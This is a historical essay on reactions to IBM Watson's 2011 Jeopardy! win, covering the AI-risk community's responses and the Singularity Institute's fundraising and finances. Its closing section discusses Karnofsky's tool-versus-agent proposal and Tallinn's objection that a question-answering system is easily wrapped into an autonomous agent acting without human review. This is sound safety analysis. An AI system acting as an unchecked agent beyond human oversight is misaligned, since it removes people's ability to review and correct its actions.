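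In his argument from the roundworm, Shermer assumes that people have to understand a brain before they can build a machine that matches it. Watson was some evidence against this, because IBM's team beat Jennings without finding out how his brain answered clues, using largely different methods. *Kasparov on significance of AI playing* (2011) includes a similar remark by Kasparov about chess, that computers can reproduce the results of human thought by an entirely different method, and that this is a success if only the result matters. Shermer's distrust of convenient dates is more reasonable. It is a good reason to discount Kurzweil's forecast, but it doesn't support a forecast of several centuries.

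Aaronson made the most interesting attempt to work out what Watson implied for the future. A reader asked whether the match had changed the pessimistic view of human-like AI that he had earlier defended in a recorded conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He replied that it had, joking that his best guess had fallen from about 5,000 years to about 4,000, and admitted that he had made up both numbers. More seriously, he wrote that if nobody could have built Watson ten years earlier, this was great news for AI. It would suggest that the main obstacle had been a shortage of computing power and memory, not ignorance of how the brain is organised. Computing power was growing quickly, so such an obstacle would go away by itself.

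His readers disagreed about whether Watson would have been feasible in 2000. One pointed out that Watson's hardware could perform about 80 trillion operations per second, compared with 4.9 trillion for the fastest supercomputer of November 2000. If Watson's speed depended only on this figure, the older machine would have needed roughly 50 to 80 seconds per clue, where Watson took three to five. That is too slow for *Jeopardy!*, but the answers would have been just as good. PIQUANT had about 20 minutes for each TREC question and still got most of them wrong, so it was not limited by computing time.

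Better methods and better sources of text must account for much of the difference. Another reader thought the most important change was Wikipedia, which began in 2001. Faster computers helped indirectly by letting the IBM team run thousands of experiments. Watson only partly supports the idea that more computing power would be enough. It gives somewhat more support to the idea that machines could make great progress with language by combining computing power with large amounts of text and patient engineering.

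These arguments supported pessimism about DeepQA much better than pessimism about AI. People had written Watson's scoring programs and prepared it for particular kinds of clue, and progress was already slowing by 2010, so it was reasonable to doubt that more work of the same kind would produce a machine that could take on new tasks by itself. But this didn't show that AGI was centuries or even decades away, because researchers might reach it by other methods. Fortune observed that existing systems were specialised and concluded that AGI was distant, without explaining why the second followed from the first.

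### "Our new computer overlords"

Commentators rarely asked whether progress like Watson's had any bearing on safety, and when they mentioned dangerous machines, they were usually joking. Jennings set the tone when he wrote a line adapted from *The Simpsons* under his last answer. In the show, a newsreader who believes that giant ants are about to conquer the Earth hurriedly welcomes his new "insect overlords". The phrase was already a stock joke by 2011, and people replaced the insects with whatever suited the occasion. Linguists call such a phrase a snowclone, and Language Log's *Could Watson parse a snowclone?* (2011) asked whether Watson could have made sense of this one.

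Jennings takes the same tone in *My Puny Human Brain*, the essay he wrote afterwards. He says he had pictured himself as the "Great Carbon-Based Hope" against thinking machines that, if Hollywood is right, will run amok and destroy everyone. PBS NewsHour's *Watson Wins* (2011) called Watson "IBM's Frankenstein of trivia". The Catholic magazine America brought up HAL, Skynet and Colossus, all murderous film computers. Salon (2011) conceded that Watson might eventually make people's jobs irrelevant, but reassured readers that it was "just a really smart box" without charisma or empathy.

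Vice directly but briefly addressed the fear of a robot rebellion, dismissing it as premature because Watson remained a tool. This was true of Watson, but it did not answer people like Yudkowsky, who were worried about much more capable systems that did not exist yet. Commentators hardly discussed whether there was any reason in 2011 to prepare for those systems.

There were a few exceptions. The journalist Torie Bosch reportedly called in Slate for serious discussion instead of jokes about a robot apocalypse, but the article's date is uncertain and it may not have been part of the immediate reaction to the match. A reader of the magazine America commented that people should build rules into such machines well before they really needed them. Kasparov's remarks about medicine also concerned safety in a sense, but he was worried that doctors would trust an unreliable machine too much, not that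 people would lose control of one.

Langford came closest to the concerns of the AI risk community. He distinguished several levels of machine intelligence and called the highest "Pandora's box". A machine at this level could reprogram itself efficiently, in any domain, and so keep improving, with results that would be difficult to predict. This closely resembles Good's intelligence explosion, although Langford did not discuss how anyone might prepare for it. He said he was watching for serious evidence of a machine at this level, or of one that could pass for a person in conversation, and he did not count Watson as either.

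Aaronson wondered what Yudkowsky and others who expected superhuman AI would make of the match. He guessed that their reaction would be closer to "meh, trivial" than to "told you so", and invited them to correct him.

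## What did people worried about AI risk say and do about Watson?

Aaronson's guess was partly right. Several people on LessWrong thought Watson's win was fairly trivial, although others were impressed. The Singularity Institute used the win for publicity, so it is wrong to say there was no response. But there is no sign that Watson changed anyone's research.

### Expectations before the match

In the poll at their Oxford conference in January 2011, Sandberg and Bostrom asked how likely Watson was to win. The median answer was 64.5 percent, and answers ranged from 30 to 90 percent. Philosophers were the most sceptical, with a median of 50 percent, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Sandberg announced the results in April in a blog post, *When will we get our robot overlords?* (2011), and described the median as "a fairly mild confidence in Watson".

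These answers limit how much the bare result could have taught the participants. Let *W* be Watson's win and *H* any hypothesis about the future of AI. Then

P(*H* | *W*) = P(*H* and *W*) / P(*W*) ≤ P(*H*) / P(*W*).

For someone who gave Watson a 64.5 percent chance of winning, the win could multiply the probability of any hypothesis by at most 1/0.645, or about 1.55. The median participant gave human-level machine intelligence a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2028. A person with both median answers could therefore raise that 10 percent to at most 15.5 percent. Even that would require having been certain that Watson would win if human-level AI was coming by 2028. A shift of a couple of percentage points seems more realistic, though they could have learned more from how Watson played than from the result.

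Participants in the poll were also asked to name any milestone that would lead them to expect human-level AI within five years. They suggested, among other things, a machine with the abilities of a toddler, a working simulation of a monkey's brain, an AI as good at AI research as a person, and victory in an Oxford Union-style debate. Nobody suggested winning a quiz show, although a later question on the same form was about Watson. Only 35 people returned the form, and some of them were probably not worried about AI at all. Still, their answers suggest that people who had thought about the subject did not see *Jeopardy!* as a warning sign before the match, so they had no need to explain away Watson's win afterwards.

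### The LessWrong discussion in February

On the day of the first broadcast, a LessWrong member started a thread, *IBM’s “Watson” program to compete against “Jeopardy” champions tonight*, to remind others to watch. The member thought the event was "a bit of a cheesy PR thing" and would have preferred IBM to put the program online for anyone to question. Trivia also seemed to them like one of the easier tests, since keywords alone rule out most possible answers.

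Much of the discussion was about how Watson worked. One member attended a panel with some of IBM's team and reported their explanation of the Toronto answer. Others asked why Watson's confidences could add up to more than 100 percent, and got a correct reply. They were curious and fairly well informed, but they mostly treated Watson as an interesting piece of engineering, much as Aaronson's readers did.

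The bluntest sceptic on LessWrong complained that the media, and even LessWrong itself, were too impressed by what amounted to "heuristic database lookups". The sceptic argued that a trivia quiz plays to a computer's strengths, and that researchers had already tried large databases of associated keywords in the 1980s and reached a dead end. Another member replied that the older projects had failed mainly because the databases had to be enormous and people had to enter new facts and relations by hand. Computers could now handle the size, this member said, and Watson could take in large amounts of text and work out many of the associations itself.

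The reply was the better argument, since PIQUANT had also searched a lot of text and done badly. But the reply only addressed the claim that Watson was old technology. The sceptic could still have said that Watson had no bearing on general intelligence.

A researcher who had written a doctoral thesis on statistical parsing, the automatic analysis of sentence structure, addressed that point more directly. The researcher considered Watson substantially better than other question-answering systems, but thought it was probably heading for a "local maximum", a term from optimisation for a solution that small changes can't improve, even though better ones exist elsewhere. IBM might keep improving Watson's score by refining its keywords and statistics without getting closer to a general method for handling language. The researcher thought a general method needed a proper grammar and a parser, which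 would turn a sentence into a representation of its meaning that many programs could use.

The researcher admitted that parsing was still usually less practical than an improvised solution to any particular task. Someone then asked how close Watson was to the top of its hill. The researcher, who was the person best qualified to judge, had based the first opinion on a guess about Watson's design, and withdrew it in the same thread after looking through IBM's overview paper. Watson did parse sentences and work out who had done what to whom, but it combined dozens of methods, and the researcher was no longer sure because it was hard to tell how much each contributed to the final answer.

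Another member found it hard to dismiss the intuition that general AI would arrive through a series of increasingly impressive systems like Watson, with people realising over decades or even centuries that computers could do everything humans could. Someone replied that this described machines without sentience adapting perfectly to the human environment, which they called "a somewhat terrifying idea". This reply came closer than any other in the thread to the community's main worry, but the discussion of it went no further.

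The disagreement in this short exchange affects how seriously to take any narrow success. If general AI is the sum of many narrow systems, Watson was a step towards it, and counting such steps is a sensible way to estimate how much time remains. Good's argument gives these steps much less weight. It focuses on whether a machine can design better machines, and we might learn very little about when that will happen from a long run of wins at games and quizzes. Someone who held Good's view could therefore be very worried about AI and still find Watson uninteresting.

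One member expected a "media frenzy" after the match and thought some of the attention would reach the Singularity Institute. This person hoped the Institute would use it well, but no one suggested how.

### Watson in a fundraising appeal

The Institute made some use of that attention five months later, when it opened a summer fundraising drive on 22 July 2011. A group of donors promised to match gifts until the end of August, up to $125,000. The archived text of MIRI's *Announcing the $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011) has been edited since, because it uses the name the Institute adopted in 2013.

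In the appeal, the Institute called 2011 a "huge" year for AI and said Watson's victory made it clear that the field was "making steady progress". It quoted and agreed with Torie Bosch's call for serious discussion instead of robot-apocalypse jokes. Bosch's call must therefore have appeared by that July. The Institute added that it had been thinking about safe and ethical AI long before the Singularity reached the cover of *TIME*.

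The appeal's careful phrase "steady progress" did not imply that Watson was close to general intelligence, or that AGI would come sooner than people had thought. But the appeal also did not explain why a quiz-playing computer made Friendly AI more urgent. The most natural explanation is that AI was advancing and might one day become dangerous, which was equally true before the match.

Only one sentence of the appeal mentioned Watson. Most of the rest listed what the Institute had done since the start of 2010 and what it planned to do next. It had published seven research papers, including one by Yudkowsky on decision theory, and had helped the philosopher David Chalmers with a paper on the Singularity. It planned to write three chapters for an academic book and a document setting out open research problems in Friendly AI. None of this writing concerned Watson or question answering. The Institute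 also planned to hold the next Singularity Summit. It used Watson as a reason to donate, but the appeal doesn't show whether anyone donated because of it.

Some of the people most likely to donate did not accept even this modest use of Watson. When the appeal reached LessWrong, one member quoted the sentence about Watson and asked whether people there generally believed it. The member thought Watson looked like a few machine learning algorithms that approached *Jeopardy!* in an extremely artificial way, much as chess programs approach chess. Another replied that Watson was a big deal, though not an extremely big one, and that a result like it might be the best narrow AI achievement in a typical year and the flashiest in three to five years.

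The longest argument was about the airport clue that Watson had answered with Toronto. A critic pointed out that a reasonably smart person can invent a method for such a clue on the spot: think of large American cities, recall the names of their airports, and check whether any sounds like a battle or a war hero. The critic said Watson had all the necessary facts but could not come up with the method.

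An opponent objected that whatever allows people to invent methods must itself be a method, only a more complicated one, so Watson and people did not differ in kind. The critic asked why IBM had not simply programmed that more complicated method into Watson. The opponent answered that IBM's developers did not know how, and that presumably nobody did. The critic thought this settled the matter, and compared AI in 2011 to rocketry in 1900, when armies had crude rockets but no idea how to build the really destructive ones that came later.

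The two positions were closer than they sounded. If there is no difference in kind, a general AI is possible in principle, but if nobody knows how to build one, Watson was still far from it. Most people at the Singularity Institute would probably have agreed with both positions. The comparison with rockets is less reassuring than the critic seems to have intended. The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile in 1957, less than sixty years after 1900. On that timescale, someone who took the danger seriously in 2011 would have had a few decades to prepare, which is roughly what the participants in Oxford expected.

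One contributor, writing below an appeal for money to make AI safe, doubted that Watson was anywhere near an AGI. But they noted that the history of AI seemed to consist mostly of failures and applied successes such as Deep Blue and Watson, so they chose to root for the successes. The argument was mainly about whether Watson deserved to be called AI, and hardly touched on whether the win made safety work more urgent.

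### What the Institute planned to work on

The Singularity Institute's strategic plan, published in August, a few weeks after the appeal, never mentions Watson. The first of its three core strategies was to solve open research problems in Friendly AI theory and related fields. The Institute meant to clarify the problems and then recruit people who could solve them, partly by visiting universities, mathematics olympiads and programming contests. Yudkowsky was to finish his books on rationality and return to research on Friendly AI.

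Watson was of little use to this kind of research because it did not rewrite its own design and its developers had fixed its goal. Knowing every detail of DeepQA would not have brought a researcher any closer to an answer. The Institute therefore had a reason, consistent with its priorities, to leave Watson out of its theoretical work.

But Watson was relevant to another item in the plan. The Institute intended to estimate the current level of risk from AI, which included estimating the prospects for AGI and modelling the paths that might lead to an intelligence explosion. It could have done a short study of how much of Watson's improvement over PIQUANT came from faster computers, how much from better sources of text and how much from engineering. Aaronson's readers were arguing about almost the same question in blog comments, and IBM had already published many of the figures. There is no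 sign that the Institute attempted such a study. This omission seems more serious than the absence of Watson from Friendly AI theory, because the study would have been fairly cheap and the question was already on the Institute's list.

Anyone alarmed by Watson would also have struggled to find something to work on. Luke Muehlhauser joined the Institute as an intern in April 2011, and one of his first suggestions was a technical document on the open problems. He explains in *Proposal for “Open Problems in Friendly AI”* that people who became persuaded that Friendly AI mattered usually asked first what the technical research agenda was, and the Institute had not explained much of it. He also believed that much of the agenda should stay secret. He made the suggestion about two months after the match, but his stated reason had nothing to do with Watson.

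### The Singularity Summit

The Institute made its most prominent use of Watson at the Singularity Summit in New York on 15 and 16 October 2011. It had decided on this well before the appeal. The Kurzweil Library's *Singularity Summit 2011* (2011), a notice from 28 June, already lists Ray Kurzweil and Ken Jennings as speakers on Watson. The blog post *towards a mind stretching weekend in new york* (2011) reproduces a press release whose title said the Summit would "Explore Watson Victory in Jeopardy".

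Another blog's post, also titled *Singularity Summit 2011* (2011), quotes a later announcement that gives the theme as Watson's victory and its future applications, such as in medicine. Kurzweil was to open the conference with a talk on the progress from Eliza, a simple conversation program of the 1960s, through Watson to a machine that could pass the Turing test. Dan Cerutti, the IBM vice president in charge of commercializing Watson, was to speak on its medical uses, and Jennings was to give the closing keynote. The 25 speakers also included the economist Tyler Cowen on the economic effects of new technology, the investor Peter Thiel, the neuroscientist Christof Koch and the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn.

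This counts as a response, and a fairly large one for an organisation of this kind. The commentators in the previous section mostly joked about dangerous machines, whereas the Institute took the danger seriously and used the year's most famous AI system to attract people to its Summit. Major newspapers and magazines usually covered the event.

It is less clear that the Institute used Watson to argue for its concerns. The announced subjects of the talks on Watson were progress towards the Turing test, a business opportunity and the experience of losing to a machine. Kurzweil or Jennings may have discussed risks, but neither man's subject required it. In its strategic plan, the Institute said that the Summit spread its message, raised funds and sometimes brought in researchers, and that it was beginning to make a profit. Jennings, a well-known quiz champion, helped at least with fundraising,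 whether or not anyone connected his defeat with an intelligence explosion.

At the Summit, Yudkowsky presented the Institute's own research in a talk on open problems in Friendly AI. LessWrong members later asked for his slides, and Muehlhauser posted a list of the problems, then the slides. Members also discussed anthropic reasoning, which concerns what an observer can infer from the fact that it exists and sees what it sees. One member doubted that this needed separate treatment, arguing that a utility-maximising agent would deal with it automatically. This exchange was much closer to the Institute's work than anything in the threads about Watson.

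After the Summit, the Institute held a two-day workshop on strategy. According to a LessWrong discussion of the resulting report, *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress toward a positive Singularity?*, one of the main subjects was whole brain emulation, which means copying the structure of a particular brain in enough detail to run it on a computer. The participants considered whether humanity should try to speed up this technology and tentatively concluded that it should not.

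The group decided the question on timing. It thought that work on emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligent machines sooner, and that having less time to prepare would probably lower the chance of a good outcome. It put that chance at roughly 14 percent if people built AI directly before anyone emulated a brain. Evidence about the speed of AI progress therefore mattered a great deal to the people at the workshop, who met just after a conference about Watson. Yet nobody mentioned Watson in the forum discussion of their report.

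### Did any research follow?

At least one piece of the community's serious writing mentioned Watson, but as an example of what its authors were not worried about. In December 2011 Muehlhauser posted part of *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2* (2011) on LessWrong as lukeprog. This draft of "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", the chapter he wrote with Anna Salamon, already described Watson as "not an AI but merely a narrow AI".

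This was less dismissive than it sounds, because the chapter used "AI" only for systems with general, roughly human-level abilities, and no system in 2011 had them. The classification was correct and helped readers avoid a common confusion. But it left open whether a large advance in a narrow system was evidence about when a general one might arrive, which was a harder question and a more useful one for a chapter on the likelihood of human-level AI.

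Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom is known to have written an essay or paper about the match in 2011 or 2012. A LessWrong comment from 2010 had connected Watson with an earlier debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Bostrom was already working on a book about the intelligence explosion, and the Future of Humanity Institute held a workshop on part of the manuscript on 17 January 2011, four weeks before the first broadcast. At the same conference, Bostrom spoke on the problem of controlling a superintelligence and Yudkowsky on why Friendly AI was "Not That Simple", so both had chosen their subjects before Watson's televised win.

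Published writing gives an incomplete picture of what these people thought, because they did much of their work in private. An insider in the LessWrong discussion of the workshop wrote that researchers from the Singularity Institute, Oxford and elsewhere had spent thousands of hours talking about strategy and had published almost none of it. The Institute had also held a series of ten-hour strategy meetings. Watson may well have come up in these conversations, and it may have led some participants to expect AGI a little sooner. Some forum posts and web pages from 2011 have probably also disappeared.

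A research programme would be harder to overlook than a change of mind, because it normally produces papers, talks and requests for funding. The Institute's appeal and strategic plan both list its projects in some detail, and neither includes one on Watson. Muehlhauser preferred secrecy, so there could have been a project they didn't list, but he wanted to protect ideas about how to build a Friendly AI. The Institute would have had little reason to hide a study of what Watson implied about the pace of progress, and the study would have been good material for its next appeal.

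## How large was the AI risk community, and did it grow after the match?

In February 2011, the month of the match, the Singularity Institute had four full-time employees and spent about $500,000 a year. The figures come from notes by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, on his interviews with Jasen Murray and others at the Institute. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000; the president, Michael Vassar, $60,000; the chief operating officer, Amy Willey, $50,000; and the researcher Anna Salamon, $36,000. The Institute gave room and board to a changing group of fellows, and paid a few people $1,500 a month on top. The fellows programme cost about $15,000 a month.

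Even this small staff did not spend all its time on AI. Yudkowsky was writing two books on rationality. Vassar was planning a panel of experts to make sense of the scientific literature on subjects such as diet. Salamon and a colleague, Carl Shulman, were trying to publish the Institute's ideas in academic journals, and two others were preparing work for a conference on AGI. So apart from the fellows, only about four people were working mainly on AI.

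The Institute had brought in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year. The investor Peter Thiel gave $250,000 of that, or between 36 and 50 percent. When Karnofsky asked whether much more money would lead to much more activity, the staff said they had no immediate plans for more funding. They thought a project to build a Friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year, but they were still laying the groundwork.

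Nobody mentions Watson in the notes, but little can be inferred from this because the exact date of the interview is unknown, and it may have taken place before the first broadcast. If it took place in the week after the match, the omission would be striking, particularly because Karnofsky suggested that the Institute prove its abilities by developing speech recognition or translation software, and Watson would have been an obvious comparison.

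### How many people supported the Institute?

The Institute was only part of the AI risk community, but it is the best place to look for growth because it worked mainly on AI risk and had to file public accounts. The Future of Humanity Institute studied many other subjects, so a change in its size would have been hard to interpret.

The Institute called itself the only organisation dedicated to the problem. Louie Helm, who worked there, added in a December 2011 appeal on LessWrong that it had been working on the problem "longer than anybody". Organisations seeking money have reason to make such claims, but this one had some outside support. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype founder, lived in Estonia and looked for a group nearer home that took the problem as seriously. He explained in a statement included in MIRI's *Tallinn-Evans Challenge Grant Success!* that he had found none, so he decided to support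 one ten time zones away.

The number of supporters depends heavily on how much commitment it takes to count as one. LessWrong had far more monthly visitors than the Singularity Summit had attendees. The Institute's announcement of Tallinn's matching offer put the Summit's 2010 audience at just over 600, although its later strategic plan gave a higher figure. Even fewer people gave money in 2012. *Author's Note Ch. 97*, which Yudkowsky attached to his serial novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, reports that the Institute had 280 donors that year, 20 of whom gave more than $5,000. About 3,000 people donated at least once between 2000 and the start of 2013.

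The note also mentions a supporter who had become the 18th-largest donor in the Institute's history by giving $200 a month, which someone on an ordinary salary could afford.

Public fundraising had barely begun. In a comment on *SIAI* (2011), an analysis of the Institute's tax filings that a LessWrong member published in May, Helm pointed to the Institute's donation page on Facebook. The page had raised $9,606 in total, which made the Institute roughly the 350th most popular cause on the site, behind a charity for rescuing animals in Romania. Jeopardy! viewers who wanted to help make AI safer might have donated through a page like this.

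### The accounts from 2009 to 2013

American nonprofits of this size report their finances to the tax authorities every year on Form 990. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* gives figures from these filings from 2010 onwards. The 2009 total below is the one Willey sent to Karnofsky. ProPublica's data for these years include no headcounts, so pay serves as a rough guide to staff size.

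| | Income | Donations | Programme income | Spending | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $632,000 | – | – | – | – |
| 2010 | $915,000 | $756,000 | $159,000 | $645,000 | $201,000 |
| 2011 | $946,000 | $664,000 | $282,000 | $956,000 | $321,000 |
| 2012 | $1,634,000 | $1,006,000 | $295,000 | $1,314,000 | $428,000 |
| 2013 | $1,722,000 | $1,329,000 | $1,000 | $702,000 | $301,000 |

Donations fell by about 12 percent in 2011, the year of the match. Total income still rose by about 3 percent, because programme income, mostly from the Summit, more than made up for the drop. Some of that programme income may have been money that supporters would otherwise have donated. MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) points out that some supporters bought Summit tickets instead of donating, or donated less because they had bought a ticket.

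Spending, however, rose by 48 percent in 2011, and pay by 59 percent, so by these measures the Institute did grow after the match. But it did not need new money prompted by Watson to do so, and seems to have been spending money it had already raised. It had finished 2010 with a surplus of $270,000, and its income that year would have covered nearly all of its 2011 spending.

The larger rise in income came in 2012, and it is hard to interpret. About $332,000 of that year's income came from selling assets, probably the Summit, which Singularity University, a separate organisation, agreed to buy that December. The Institute was also setting up the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills, and MIRI found it difficult to separate CFAR's donations and expenses from its own. By 2013 the Institute no longer ran the Summit or CFAR, which explains why programme income almost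 disappeared and spending fell by nearly half.

The number of researchers changed much less than the budget. The Institute had three resident researchers in 2009 and four in 2010. In early 2014, it had three researchers working full-time on Friendly AI. These categories differ slightly, and the later group was probably more focused on technical research, but there was no large expansion in between.

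One-off events could also noticeably affect the finances of an organisation this small. In 2009 it lost $118,803 to theft, almost a fifth of that year's receipts. On a smaller scale, according to the LessWrong analysis, a payroll company recorded Yudkowsky's January 2010 pay under 2009, which distorted the figures for both years.

### Did the summer appeal do better because of Watson?

The Institute's July 2011 appeal was its most direct attempt to use Watson to raise money. According to MIRI's *2011 Summer Matching Challenge Success!* (2011), donors had given the full $125,000 target by 29 August, two days early, and matching money brought the total to $250,000.

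Tallinn and another donor, Edwin Evans, had offered to match donations up to the same amount the previous winter. That drive opened on 21 December and ended successfully on 20 January 2011, less than four weeks before the Jeopardy! match. It took about 30 days, and the summer drive took about 38, so the Institute raised the same sum slightly faster before Watson's win than after it.

This comparison is imperfect because many people give to charity in December, partly for tax reasons, which favors a winter drive. Matching drives are also a poor measure of how much people would give beyond the target, since donors have less reason to give once the matching money has run out. If Watson had made people willing to give $160,000, the announced result might still have been $125,000. Still, there is no sign that the money came in unusually quickly.

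The timing of donations during the summer drive also suggests that Watson did not prompt them. In the comments on *2011 summer matching challenge success*, the announcement on LessWrong, one member recalled that the total had been below $30,000 about two weeks earlier. If this member remembered correctly, more than three-quarters of the donations came near the end, after the sentence about Watson had been online for several weeks. The simplest explanation is the approaching deadline. A commenter in the same discussion raised another possibility, that the surge coincided with Yudkowsky's announcement of when new chapters of the Harry Potter story would appear.

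The next drive makes a lasting effect look less likely. It began on 27 December with a target of $100,000, and the Institute originally meant to close it on 20 January. MIRI's *2011-2012 Winter Fundraiser Completed* (2012) reports that it ran until 20 February and raised $143,049 from 101 people. This was a respectable result, but it took 56 days. By then the Institute seems to have preferred other evidence that AI mattered. MIRI's *2011 Machine Intelligence Research Institute Winter Fundraiser* (2011) began its case that AI was "more relevant than ever" with recent academic books on machine ethics and military-funded research on lethal robots.

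Watson more plausibly helped to bring in money through the Summit. Programme income rose by $123,000 in 2011, when Watson was the conference's theme and Jennings was on the programme. Some people probably bought tickets to see him. But the Summit also moved from San Francisco to New York that year, and its income had been growing since the Institute started to charge for admission in 2008. Programme income was slightly higher in 2012, without Watson as the theme. Most of the increase would probably have happened with another famous speaker. The Institute also had to pay for the conference, so only part of the extra income was available for other work.

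### What else could explain a rise?

Several other things happened at about the same time, and each could have brought in donors or staff.

The Tallinn–Evans drive causes the most trouble when comparing annual totals. It ended before the match, but donations made in January count towards 2011 in the tax filings. The 2011 total therefore includes money that people gave before they knew who had won, so it can't all be treated as a response to Watson. MIRI later avoided part of this problem by counting from March to March, since cheques from a winter drive could arrive as late as February.

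*TIME* put the Singularity on its cover in February, the same month as the match. This was probably better publicity than Watson for recruiting donors, because the article was about the Institute's own subject. A *Jeopardy!* viewer needed several more steps to reach the idea that advanced AI might be dangerous and that a small nonprofit in California was working on the problem. Because the two events were so close together, a rise in interest that spring could have come from either one.

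The Institute also ran camps in the summer of 2011 to teach rationality. One was due to run from early June to mid-August, overlapping with the summer appeal. Murray had told Karnofsky that donations had almost covered the cost of the earlier fellows programme, so people who spent time at the Institute evidently became supporters. The camps could have had the same effect, and may also account for some of the extra spending.

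Muehlhauser's arrival that April probably mattered most in the longer run. He became executive director in November, and *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* credits him with making the organisation more professional and improving its relations with donors. Such changes take time to affect income, so they fit the rise in donations in 2012 and 2013 better than the match in February 2011 does.

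There is also a much more specific explanation for 2013. Three gifts made up more than half of what MIRI raised between March 2013 and February 2014. Jed McCaleb, who had developed the Ripple currency system, gave Ripple cryptocurrency then worth $525,000, Thiel gave $250,000, and Tallinn gave $100,000.

### How large an effect could stay hidden?

When one person gives over a third of an organisation's income, changes in that person's giving can easily hide the effect of publicity on other donors. A simplified calculation shows roughly how large Watson's effect would have had to be to stand out.

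Suppose that a large donor gives an amount *G* in any year with probability *p*, and otherwise gives nothing, with each year independent of the last. The standard deviation of the change from one year to the next, which measures the typical size of the swing, is

*G* √(2*p*(1 − *p*)).

For a donor who gives $250,000 in four years out of five, this comes to about $141,000. A common rule of thumb is to take a change seriously only if it is at least twice the standard deviation. By that rule, Watson would have had to bring in about $283,000 of extra donations in a single year, or 43 percent of all donations the Institute received in 2011.

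The winter drive gives a rough idea of how many people this would have taken. Its 101 donors gave an average of $1,416 each. At that rate, Watson would have had to bring in 200 new donors, about twice as many as gave in the whole drive. A few large gifts probably raised the average, and people who had just heard of the Institute would likely have given much less. At $100 each, it would have taken about 2,800 new donors, nearly as many as had ever donated.

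Thiel may have been more dependable than the calculation assumes. If the chance of a gift each year was 95 percent, the threshold falls to about $154,000, which still requires 109 new donors at the winter average. But even a completely dependable donor can distort the yearly totals by changing when he gives. If someone who normally gives $250,000 every December waits until January one year, the first year's total falls by $250,000 and the second year's rises by the same amount. The difference between the two years shifts by $500,000, although the donor is no more or less generous.

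Thiel was not the only donor who could do this. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists his foundation, Tallinn and Evans among the contributors who have each given at least $500,000 in total. The LessWrong analysis found the same pattern in 2007, when three people gave $323,000 between them. Its author had expected a broad base of small donors and admitted to being badly wrong.

Annual totals are therefore a poor way to detect a response of the size Watson might realistically have produced. If the match led 20 people to send $200 each, the Institute received an extra $4,000, or 0.6 percent of its donations for the year, which is too little to notice in the accounts.

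### What donors said about themselves

A better test is to ask donors how they found the Institute, since each donor counts once, however much they gave. In early 2014, MIRI asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013, and about 35 replied. Twenty-one had first found it through Yudkowsky's posts on LessWrong or *Overcoming Bias*, the blog where he had written earlier. Four had found it through the Harry Potter story, and the remaining ten or so in other ways.

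So at least 70 percent of these donors had arrived through one man's writing. MIRI also reported that it was still very hard to win donors who had not already spent a long time with ideas about rationality, effective altruism or catastrophic risk. Watson mostly reached people who had never encountered these ideas, so even a large television audience would probably not have produced many donors within a year.

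The survey does not rule out that Watson brought some people in. Some of the ten could have become interested after the match. Someone might also have watched it, searched the web for articles about AI, found Yudkowsky's posts and later named those posts as their first contact. The survey covered only people who were giving substantial sums two years later, so it would have missed anyone who sent $50 in 2011 and then lost interest.

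The evidence about staff is somewhat stronger. There were only four full-time employees, so colleagues would probably have known why a fifth had joined. No employee or researcher is known to have joined because of Watson, and nothing connects Muehlhauser's arrival with the match. It would be easier to overlook a visiting fellow who stayed for a few months, or a forum member who started reading in 2011 and began research much later.

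The Institute's spending rose in 2011 and its donations rose strongly afterwards, so "no visible growth" can only mean that nothing links this growth to Watson. The accounts make a very large effect hard to believe. If Watson had brought in $500,000 of donations in 2011, all other donations that year, including any that arrived in January from the Tallinn–Evans drive, would have totalled only $164,000. But an effect of a few thousand dollars, or even a few tens of thousands, is compatible with the figures.

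## Did later warnings about AI make use of Watson's win?

Several later warnings used Watson's win, but mostly as an illustration. Between 2012 and 2014, Watson appeared in a critique of the Singularity Institute, in two warnings by prominent scientists and in Bostrom's book on superintelligence. Each of these writers could have made the same argument without it. Nobody seems to have said that the win had a delayed effect on anyone's concern about AI.

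### Watson as a "tool"

A critic of the Institute made the most interesting use of Watson. In May 2012, Karnofsky (2012) told LessWrong readers in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the Institute to donors. One of his objections was that the Institute assumed an AGI would be an "agent", which pursues a goal by acting in the world, and neglected the possibility of building a "tool".

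His main example of a tool was Google Maps. It scores possible routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. The program does not drive the car, and it has no reason to trick anyone into taking a particular road.

Karnofsky wrote that tools and agents both start by using data to calculate which action would do best by some measure. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool describes it to a person, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. He thought programmers could separate these two steps in nearly all modern software, and so choose which kind of second step to write. His examples included Watson, Siri and the chess program Rybka. He wrote that Watson had run in "agent mode" on *Jeopardy!* but could easily just display its top answers with a score for each.

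This fits Watson well, because IBM could have removed the programs that decided when to buzz and how much to bet without changing how Watson found its answers.

But Watson also illustrates an objection that Jaan Tallinn had raised a year earlier, in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), the record of a call and the emails that followed. Tallinn argued that a system that only answers questions can easily be turned into an agent, because someone can connect it to a simple "master" program that repeatedly asks it what to do and carries out the answers. Watson's buzzing and betting programs were a harmless version of this. IBM had a good reason to add them, since a person who had to read Watson's list before pressing the button would usually have been too slow. People competing for higher stakes might feel the same pressure to let a system act without waiting for a person.

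Karnofsky had considered a race of this kind. He thought that anyone reckless enough to release an AGI as an agent would not slow down to apply a theory of Friendly AI, so security measures would be needed to stop such people. That is a reasonable doubt about the Institute's plan, but it does not guarantee that AGI would remain a tool.

He used Watson again when he questioned whether "intelligent" and "Friendly" were separate properties. It seemed to him that Watson's programmers could judge its intelligence only by whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give. Developers might therefore build in what people want as a natural part of making a system work. This argument is weaker because IBM could check Watson against thousands of clues whose answers it already knew, but nobody would have such a list for questions that no human can answer.

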